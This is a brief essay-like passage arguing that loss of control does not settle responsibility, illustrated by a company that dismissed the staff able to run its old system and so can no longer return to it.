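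Even a real loss of control doesn't settle who is responsible for it. If a company dismisses the people who could run the old system and then can't go back to it, its managers may truthfully say that they have no choice now, but they did have a choice when they dismissed those people.
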